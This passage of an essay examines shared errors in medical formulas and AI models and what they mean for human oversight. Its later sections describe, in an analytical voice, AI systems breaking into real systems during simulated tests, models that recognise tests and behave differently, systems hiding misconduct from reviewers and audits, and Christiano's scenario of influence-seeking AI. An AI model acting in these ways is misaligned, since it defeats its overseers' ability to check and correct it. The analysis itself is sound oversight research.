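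Doctors had an independent warning before the guidelines appeared. In 2008, POISE, an international trial of more than 8,000 patients, reported that more patients died with the drug than without it. The guideline committee weighed that result against the favourable Dutch ones, and the guidance changed substantially only after the misconduct inquiry had shown which results to distrust. The POISE result was of limited use while doctors still believed the Dutch ones.

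### A formula for kidney function

Formulas resemble AI models more closely than customs or guidelines do, and American medicine recently abandoned one that it had used for more than two decades. Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so a laboratory can estimate how well they work from a patient's creatinine level, age and sex. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, describe two widely used equations, from 1999 and 2009, that also raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 21 and 16 percent. The developers had found that Black participants had higher creatinine levels than others with the same measured kidney function, and attributed this to greater muscle mass. Mohottige and colleagues consider the evidence for that explanation badly flawed. Staff in the 1999 study had assigned race themselves, apparently by looking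 at patients' skin.

The adjustment mattered most at fixed thresholds. American patients can qualify for time on the kidney transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an estimate of almost 21 under the 2009 equation and would not yet have qualified. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found that, without the adjustment, estimates for Black patients with kidney disease would have fallen below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

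Researchers can check the equations by infusing a chemical and measuring how fast the kidneys clear it. Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*, found 12 studies that had tested the equations this way in Black adults, both with and without the adjustment. Most found the estimates better without it. The table shows four results for the 2009 equation, in the same units as the transplant threshold.

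| Black adults studied | Number | Typical error with the adjustment | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast | 494 | 13.3 too high | 0.0 |
| South Africa (mixed race) | 80 | 20.3 too high | 7.9 too high |
| United Kingdom, one large hospital | 266 | 20.0 too high | 7.0 too high |
| United States, pooled studies | 2,601 | 0.0 | 4.0 too low |

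The American result explains why the adjustment could look sound for so long to the people who used it most. It is also less independent than the others, because the pooled data appear to be largely the data researchers had used to build the equation.

Whether the adjustment was an error is still disputed. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends it, arguing that a given estimate from the 2009 equation meant nearly the same measured kidney function in Black patients as in others, which is not true of the equation that replaced it. But the study of transplant eligibility found that the adjusted estimates were too high in patients whose kidney function was close to the transplant threshold. An equation can therefore be accurate for the average American patient but not for patients near a treatment threshold, whose care depends on it most.

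Outside data came early in this case too. In 2008, a South African team compared the 1999 equation with and without its race adjustment, but the first American hospital to drop the adjustment, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, did so only in March 2017. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, the change came after Harvard medical students asked their professor why the formula raised kidney function estimates for the people at greatest risk of kidney disease. UCSF's *Yearslong push to remove racist bias from kidney testing gains new ground* (2020) describes many petitions and papers from students and doctors at other universities. A national task force then compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and in 2021 recommended an equation without race.

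Laboratories routinely reported the adjusted figure, so practice varied little, and dissent did more in this case than variation did. It probably helped that the students were still learning the rule and had no past decisions to defend. A profession that consults an AI model will also have students, but they may be asking the same model why the rule exists.

The profession took 22 years to decide on a change to the equation but made most of that change in little more than a year, largely because a few suppliers handled so much of the testing. Two laboratory companies, Quest and LabCorp, switched to the new equation during 2022. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* reports that they alone account for over 40 percent of American test volume. By late October 2022, 70 percent of recent reports in a database of 167 million patients used the new equation.

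Repairing the harm took longer. In 2023, the network that runs the American transplant system required hospitals to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that transplant centres had applied the policy unevenly.

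To regain lost time, patients also need old laboratory results that show when they would have qualified. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 38 percent of eligible Black patients at one hospital did not have them. The error in the kidney equations is about as easy to trace as a shared error can be, because anyone with a creatinine result can recalculate the estimate, but many patients still could not prove how much time they had lost.

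### Sepsis alerts in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, the health-record company Epic released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of the stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis.

Epic's own figures were much better. Such models are commonly judged by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 50 percent is no better than a coin toss. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives this figure as 76 to 83 percent according to Epic and 63 percent in the outside test. Epic and the outside test defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospitals'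 billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that this amounts to predicting the sepsis that clinicians recognise, although they also miss some cases.

That choice matters more for shared errors than the low score does. A model trained on cases doctors caught has few examples of the cases they missed, so it is likely to be weakest on the patients for whom a second opinion would be most useful. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports a related suspicion that some of the health data the model uses already reflect a doctor's concern about sepsis. If a doctor orders a test because she is worried and the order raises the model's score, the alert looks like independent confirmation but partly reflects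 her own judgment.

The model's error rate varied between hospitals. Outside tests of the original version produced scores from 47 to 83 percent, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences in method probably explain part of the spread. But the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

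This fault was widely shared, but the 2021 test does not show that it caused a widely shared medical error. For that to happen, doctors would have had to become less watchful because the model gave no alert. The model also did some good, since it flagged 183 of the patients with sepsis (7 percent) who had not received antibiotics promptly.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored 82 to 92 percent, while the original scored 65 to 84 percent on the same patients. The new version still produced many false alarms. When they set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

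The risk score needed to catch that 60 percent ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so hospitals using the same cut-off would miss very different shares of their patients. Local adjustment can prevent this and also makes the copies of the model somewhat less alike.

Every hospital using the new version shares a weakness. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this limitation applied to 30 percent of patients with sepsis. Because Epic told hospitals about it, they can cover these patients with a nurse or a simpler checklist, which they could not do for a weakness they didn't know about.

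An update can correct every copy of a shared model only if all the customers install it. Epic's original model stayed in use after its fault was published and Epic supplied a better version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, which is a standard way to identify cases in large databases. They acknowledge that this method has a limit, which is especially serious for shared errors. If a patient has sepsis but the model gives a low score and the doctors never suspect it, the study records the patient as free of sepsis and counts the low score as a correct prediction. The model therefore appears to perform better when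 the doctors miss the same cases it does.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care had a similar fault in its target. It predicted each patient's future cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave the Black patients lower scores. At the hospital they studied, removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

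The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so a buyer who tested it against its stated purpose would have found nothing wrong. Comparing hospitals would not have revealed the fault either, because those that bought similar tools were also predicting costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the patients' medical records and could compare the algorithm's scores with a different measure of need, the number of chronic illnesses. Working with the manufacturer, they found that predicting health as well as cost removed 84 percent of the bias.

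The developers in this case and of Epic's first sepsis model treated records of what the health system had done, such as billing or prescribing, as evidence of what patients had needed. Both cases are in the past and involved much simpler methods than today's language models, but a language model that learns from doctors' notes and published guidance could pick up a profession's omissions in the same way.

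### People whom every product fails

Epic's model and the care-management algorithm were single products, so a dissatisfied hospital could have tried another. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined how often switching would help. It used an audit that tested nine commercial AI systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each year from 2020 to 2022. Three competing systems were tested on each of three tasks: judging whether a review was favourable, recognising a spoken word and naming the emotion on a face.

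The table shows four of their 11 datasets. The last column is the product of the three systems' error rates, which is how often all three would fail together if they erred independently.

| Material | Errors by the best system | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FER+) | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
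| Food-delivery reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

On food-delivery reviews, both rivals also made more than half of the best system's mistakes. In those cases all three systems gave the same wrong answer, because reviews had only two possible labels. When all three misclassified a face or a digit, they may have given different wrong answers.

Shared failures were also harder to remove than other errors. When one company's system improved, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed but, on average, only 10 percent of those it did fix. Amazon's 2021 update cut its error rate on the food-delivery reviews by 2.5 percentage points. The updated system correctly judged 78 reviews that all three systems had misjudged, but it newly misjudged 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong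 stayed the same.

Some of these cases were simply hard. Toups and colleagues had labels from ten people for each picture of a face, and all three systems failed more often when the people disagreed. But the systems also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme.

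They also compared two AI models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish which were malignant. The dermatologists' results coincided even more than the models' did, so replacing people with models would not necessarily have made errors more alike. When both dermatologists were right about a lesion, the models failed together about as often as chance would predict. When both dermatologists were wrong, the models' results coincided more than chance would predict. If this pattern holds generally, doctors are a weaker safeguard in the cases where consulting a second model also fails.

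On the darkest skin, the two models were wrong together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they were wrong together 1.5 points less often than independence would predict. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. A second model was therefore a worse check for patients with dark skin, and a hospital would not have learned this from either model's accuracy alone. The comparison included only two models and two doctors, too few to draw firm conclusions about either group.

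### Forecasters after ChatGPT

If people absorb a shared model's mistakes, their collective judgments should begin to resemble the model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that three companies' models made strongly correlated forecasting errors, and it also looked for this change among people who forecast on Metaculus. For each of 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with the crowd's first forecast after the start of February 2023.

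The crowd had moved somewhat in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but both were also moving toward what eventually happened. After allowing for this, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* estimates that the crowd moved 2.3 percent of the distance toward the models' forecasts. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 percent away from them to 7.3 percent toward them, so the result is compatible with no influence or a modest one. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only about 23 percent of the time. Detecting it reliably would take around 500 questions.

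Timing weakens the test further. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months at the start of February 2023, and the forecasts used to represent AI advice came from models released later. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. As a crowd, they were far more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. A doctor facing an unfamiliar disease may have more reason to do so.

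A third study in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared people's and models' errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's bias and the models' bias had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. In technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points. For questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying models. But that figure is based on only 60 questions, eight of them about technology, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant.

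The earlier resemblance is more informative than the later change. People showed these biases before the models existed, so the models probably learned them from what people had written. A shared model is therefore more likely to confirm an old error than to introduce a strange new one. A forecaster who overrates new technology and asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats her mistake but looks like independent support.

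### Clinics where a shared model reduced errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on many clinicians using the same language model with real patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built OpenAI's GPT-4o into its medical records. The tool checked the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read a red warning before continuing but could overrule it.

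The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with about half of the clinicians using the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinics' safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

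This is the best evidence that a group of practitioners can share one language model and make fewer mistakes. The authors include Penda and OpenAI employees, who had an interest in the result, but independent physicians rated the visits. The tool's design probably helped, because it responded to what clinicians had already written, so they had to form a view before they saw the model's advice. With an earlier version, Penda had found many cases where clinicians ignored correct advice, which suggests that deferring too little was a bigger problem there than deferring too much.

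A lower total does not show whether the remaining errors affected the same kinds of patient. The reviewers also worked from the clinicians' notes. If neither the model's output nor the clinician's questions covered a symptom, the notes might give a reviewer no reason to suspect anything, although a good reviewer would notice some omissions.

Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the visits. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have detected real improvements that the physicians missed. But it may also have rated care too highly when it followed advice from a closely related model, in which case a clinic that used one OpenAI model to audit another would overestimate the benefit.

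### Why a language model's failure could leave no record

No public record yet shows a whole profession failing because its members deferred to one modern language model. The kidney equations were not AI, and nobody has proved that Epic's model caused doctors to miss sepsis.

The absence of a record is only limited reassurance, because no one is well placed to make one. Suppose that the chatbot most American doctors now consult gives harmful advice in one consultation out of 10,000, always about the same rare kind of patient. The company reports almost 27 million clinical encounters a month, so the chatbot would mislead doctors about roughly 2,700 patients every month. But a doctor who consults it 40 times a month would meet such a patient only about once in 21 years, so hundreds of thousands of doctors could use it for their whole careers without any of them seeing a pattern.

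The company would have all 2,700 questions but would not ordinarily learn what became of the patients. Hospitals know the outcomes but, as at Mount Sinai, may not know which doctors consulted the chatbot. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups explains that the researchers, working from outside, also could not trace the effects on people's lives because they did not know where companies had deployed the systems or who was using them. Co-author Kathleen Creel adds that the suppliers may not realise their products are all failing the same people.

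The evidence may also disappear. Researchers can recalculate a kidney estimate from a 20-year-old blood test, but they can't easily reconstruct what a chatbot told a doctor if nobody saved the exchange and the company has since replaced the model. If the advice led the doctor to rule out a disease, the patient's chart may not mention that disease.

Language models have also been in clinical use for only a short time. Advice to lay babies on their fronts continued for almost two decades after the first good evidence against it, and the kidney adjustment stayed in use for 22 years. At that pace, a shared error that entered practice in 2024 might not be discovered until the 2040s. Researchers could find it sooner by matching doctors' questions to patients' later records. One doctor is already studying 90 million chatbot queries, but these would not be enough by themselves because they do not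 show what happened to the patients.

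## What the evidence means for human oversight of advanced AI

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually expect a person to catch its mistakes. That person matters most when nobody else tracks the results. If a chatbot gives doctors misleading advice about one rare kind of patient, the doctor reading it may be the only one who could notice.

Human review of a model's output works as a safeguard only under two conditions. The reviewer's errors must differ from the model's, because a reviewer with the same misconception will find the wrong answer convincing. She must also examine the case herself, since her knowledge can't expose a mistake if she only glances at the output. In the experiments described earlier, doctors who judged cases alone partly met the first condition, but some lost much of their independence after they saw the model's answer.

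Correcting a shared flaw also requires that someone who can change the model hears about it. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, point out that diagnostic models stay fixed once regulators have cleared them. Unless someone has set up a way to report objections, a doctor who overrules a model corrects only that one decision, and the model will keep making the same mistake however many doctors overrule it.

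### Laws that rely on human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit, law enforcement and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reverse its output and stop it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay also covers the duty to keep automatic logs.

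A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An old model shared by hundreds of private hospitals could therefore stay in use without ever having to meet Article 14. Under the same regulation, companies no longer have to ensure that employees understand AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

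Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. Two people who work separately can still make the same mistake if they both start from the match the system proposed.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require. The policies may then do harm by creating a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and letting vendors and agencies avoid blame. Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and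 provide evidence that its overseers can do their job, and the public would review that case before the agency adopted the system.

American medical boards also rely on the individual physician. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy in which the boards' national federation holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. The federation also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how the system reached its recommendation. Accountability gives each doctor a reason to check their own cases, but it makes nobody responsible for noticing the same error across thousands of doctors' cases.

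### Why subtle flaws escape good reviewers

If a model recommends a hundred times the normal dose of a drug, almost any doctor, even one who usually defers to the model, will reject it. A subtle flaw is harder to catch because the faulty answer looks like a good one. Ashoo divides verification into three checks: whether the model's sources exist and contain what it attributes to them, whether it has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence and suits the patient. The first check is straightforward, but the last can require a doctor to redo the whole job, which removes much of the reason for consulting the model.

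Ashoo reports that junior clinicians in a September 2026 study detected only 15.8 percent of the fabrications in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher, and 13 percent of them found no fabrications. The cases were simulated, and experienced doctors might have caught more.

Deferring to a more accurate model can be reasonable, but it can also leave a subtle flaw undetected. Suppose a model is right on 999 cases in 1,000 and a practitioner working alone is right on 950. They will disagree on about 51 cases, and the model will be wrong in only one of them. If every practitioner accepts the model's answer whenever they can't see why it is wrong, nobody acts on the one disagreement that would have exposed the flaw.

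A reviewer is more likely to see why a model is wrong if she has more than its answer to examine. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three radiology departments in one teaching hospital, where AI tools regularly disagreed with the radiologists. Radiologists worked through the disagreements in only one department, where they were reading chest CT scans and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. Radiologists in the other two departments accepted or dismissed the AI's output without examining it. A single X-ray of a hand, for example, gave them almost nothing to test an unexplained result against. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may similarly need the agent's files and test results, because its summary gives her little to check.

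### Ten thousand reviewers and one flaw

Suppose 10,000 practitioners each use the same model on 2,000 cases a year, and a subtle flaw affects one case in 1,000. The model then produces 20,000 faulty answers a year, or two per practitioner. The table compares practitioners who catch 30 percent of these errors with those who have come to rely on the model and catch only 2 percent. The last row assumes that practitioners catch errors at random.

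| | Catching 30% | Catching 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught each year | 6,000 | 400 |
| Faulty answers missed each year | 14,000 | 19,600 |
| Average time between one practitioner's catches | 20 months | 25 years |
| Practitioners with two or more catches in a year | about 1,220 | about 8 |

Greater reliance on the model increases missed errors by 40 percent but cuts caught errors by 93 percent. The profession therefore loses warnings much faster than harm to its patients or clients increases.

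A practitioner who catches the flaw once in 25 years will probably take it for an odd case. The 400 catches a year across the profession are enough to reveal a pattern, but only if someone collects them. Suppose the practitioners work in 200 hospitals and report one catch in ten. Each hospital will receive about one report every five years, while a national register will receive 40 a year. Those 40 could easily be missed among thousands of reports on other subjects, so the register's staff will recognise the pattern only if each report records the kind of case and what the model advised.

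A rare error is much harder to recognise when it is spread thinly across general practice than when the affected cases are concentrated in a few places. If five specialist clinics handled all the affected cases and caught the error in only 2 percent of them, each clinic would still catch it 80 times a year.

### From correlated automation failure to layered safeguards

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more extreme kind of correlated failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He imagines society gradually handing its work to systems developed by trial and error, with training that keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that sought influence for itself would also score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, and it would keep behaving well as long as people could replace it.

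Organisations would correct the small failures they noticed. If they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that served as a warning. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off such a failure. A few systems would malfunction, and the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those in their training, where they would fail too.

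Radiologists who follow the same AI model make the same mistakes because their advice has a single source. The AI systems Christiano describes could come from many makers and still fail together, because the same crisis affects them all or gives them all the same reason to stop cooperating. Buying from several vendors would offer little protection against this kind of failure.

Christiano treats human review as one of society's defences against influence-seeking systems. He argues that such defences work only while the people or programs doing the detecting have some advantage in knowledge over what they are trying to detect. Once AI can outthink people, detection has to be automated too, and training could produce the same influence-seeking in the automated detectors. He does not claim to know how often this would happen. He mentions the reassuring possibility that training changes systems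 gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking.

In Christiano's other scenario, people train AI on what they can measure, and it becomes good at producing results that measure well, such as a fall in reported crime that comes from suppressing complaints. This can happen without an influence-seeking system. Human review can have a similar effect by leaving a model with the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose a new model has 500 obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 500 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. After developers fix everything the reviewers caught, 50 obvious flaws and 450 subtle ones remain. The model has half as many flaws, but the same reviewers would now catch only 18 percent of them, down from 50 percent.

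Later work applies the idea of correlated failure to AI safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) start from the premise that every technique for making AI safe sometimes fails. Developers therefore increasingly combine several techniques, hoping that one will work when another doesn't. How well this works depends on how correlated the failures are. Human review may add little if the reviewer reads only a summary written by an AI monitor, since she will probably miss whatever the monitor left out.

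*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. One of its conclusions is that human oversight becomes harder as systems become more autonomous, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. People may also lose the skill they need to review AI. According to Inside Privacy, the report cites a study in which clinicians' tumour detection rate during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI.

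### Whether people and AI can correct each other

If people and AI make different mistakes, an organisation could send each case to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, which people and an AI checker rated for factual accuracy. The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of the human raters was correct for 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

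Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when the human raters could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. This evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much. Once raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

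This method finds only errors the AI is unsure about. If a model confidently read rib tumours as bone, those scans would never go to a radiologist. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. On 8.9 percent of the items, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong, but combining their answers raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which answers a person should check.

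In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models on tasks closer to the supervision of advanced AI, such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour. Committees of three paid raters were right on 62.5 percent of 3,957 items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would have been right on 78 percent of the items.

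Committees with AI assistance caught fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Unassisted committees were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, though the figure would have been 62.5 percent if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's. When Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without indicating which it favoured, committees were right on only 20.6 percent of the items it got wrong.

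The reviewers corrected over two fifths fewer of Sonnet's errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent, because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the drop in corrected errors. In one safety task, committees correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2 or 84.9 percent with it, depending on the kind.

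Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the decline. Their raters were also online workers, who may defer more than specialists do. If the practitioners in the numerical example caught 20.6 percent of faulty answers, they would still catch more than 4,000 a year, enough to reveal a pattern. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks where the model was often wrong, and reviewers who see one subtle error in 1,000 cases have much less reason to stay alert.

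### Checking one model with a similar one

A practitioner who doubts a model's answer may ask another model to check it. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41 percent). The bias remained across the judges tested after they allowed for differences in accuracy.

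A second model can also change which cases a practitioner checks. Suppose two models each err on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, with an error correlation of 0.6. The second model then disagrees with 38 percent of the first one's errors. A doctor who used to check every case herself caught 30 percent of the first model's errors. She now checks only the cases where the models disagree, and resolves 80 percent of those correctly. She still catches about 30 percent of the first model's errors, in much less time, but she no longer catches any of the errors the models share.

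She could avoid this by also checking a random sample of the cases where the models agree. That would take time and usually turn up nothing, so a busy hospital might be tempted to drop it.

### What a central monitor can see

A supplier with access to all of a model's outputs can find a common flaw faster than scattered professionals. In the example with 20 million cases a year, the supplier could have experts recheck a random 20,000, which would include about 20 faulty answers. Even if the experts caught only half of them, the supplier would have about ten similar mistakes in one place within a year. It could then correct every copy of the model with one update.

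In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The update had affected a vast number of conversations, and OpenAI could reverse it for everybody. This supports correcting errors centrally, but users notice flattery fairly easily, and a rare medical error would not have produced the same public complaints.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a misjudgment that its Claude models had repeated in several cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the models broke into real systems and gave too little weight to evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic could compare the incidents, but an organisation affected by only one might have seen it as an isolated accident.

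Central monitors can also look for the wrong thing, as Epic's definition of sepsis showed, and they may not know what happened to the patients. Practitioners can make up for some of this by reporting cases for the monitors to examine.

### How much human review is enough

Human review was a weak safeguard before AI. The race adjustment stayed in medicine's kidney equations for 22 years, and Shi's unaided committees failed to correct nearly two thirds of Sonnet's errors. If practitioners would rarely have caught a subtle flaw anyway, relying on the model only slightly reduces their ability to correct it.

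But even weak review can expose a shared flaw if some practitioners keep judging cases independently and someone compares their answers with the model's. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 practitioners record their own judgment before seeing the model's. Together they handle 200,000 cases a year, including about 200 affected by the flaw. If they disagree with the model on 30 percent of the affected cases and 5 percent of the others, the affected type will stand out once someone sorts the disagreements by type. A hospital would not have to know at first who is right, as long as it noticed that its independent readers disagree with the model six times as often about rib tumours as about other cases.

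This would be a small burden for a large profession, since 99 percent of practitioners could keep working as before. It would fail if the independent readers had learned their trade from the same model and shared its misconception. It would also work poorly if nobody recognised the affected cases as a distinct type.

### Systems that might conceal their faults

The evidence from clinical tools may not apply to systems that hide their faults. A model that reads scans makes some of its errors on cases that a human reader finds easy, because it does not choose which tumours to miss. A system trying to avoid detection could confine its misconduct to work that reviewers find hard to check. Reviewers' success rate at catching ordinary mistakes would then overstate their chance of catching deliberate misconduct.

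Such a system could also defeat a central audit by behaving well whenever it recognised one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Monitors would therefore have more reason to sample real work than to rely on special tests. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the cybersecurity incidents it assessed, so those incidents provide little evidence of how well reviewers would cope with a system that was hiding something.

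People may have some advantage in detecting deception. In Shi and colleagues' deception tasks, people were right and the model was wrong in a relatively large share of cases, although automatic methods for deciding whom to believe missed many of them. Xu and colleagues found that people were slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on one set of deception questions (83.3 against 81.7 percent) but much less accurate at detecting sabotage by AI agents (42.2 against 57.8 percent). Researchers already knew the right answers to all these questions, so the tests can't measure how people would fare against deception that the researchers themselves would have missed.

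Shi and colleagues suggest that, as AI surpasses its reviewers, it may have to supply evidence, tests or smaller tasks that let people assess answers they could not have produced. For example, a person can confirm that a program passes a test without being able to write the program. But if the system under review also chooses the test, it can choose one that doesn't reveal its hidden fault, so the reviewer would need at least some tests from an independent source.
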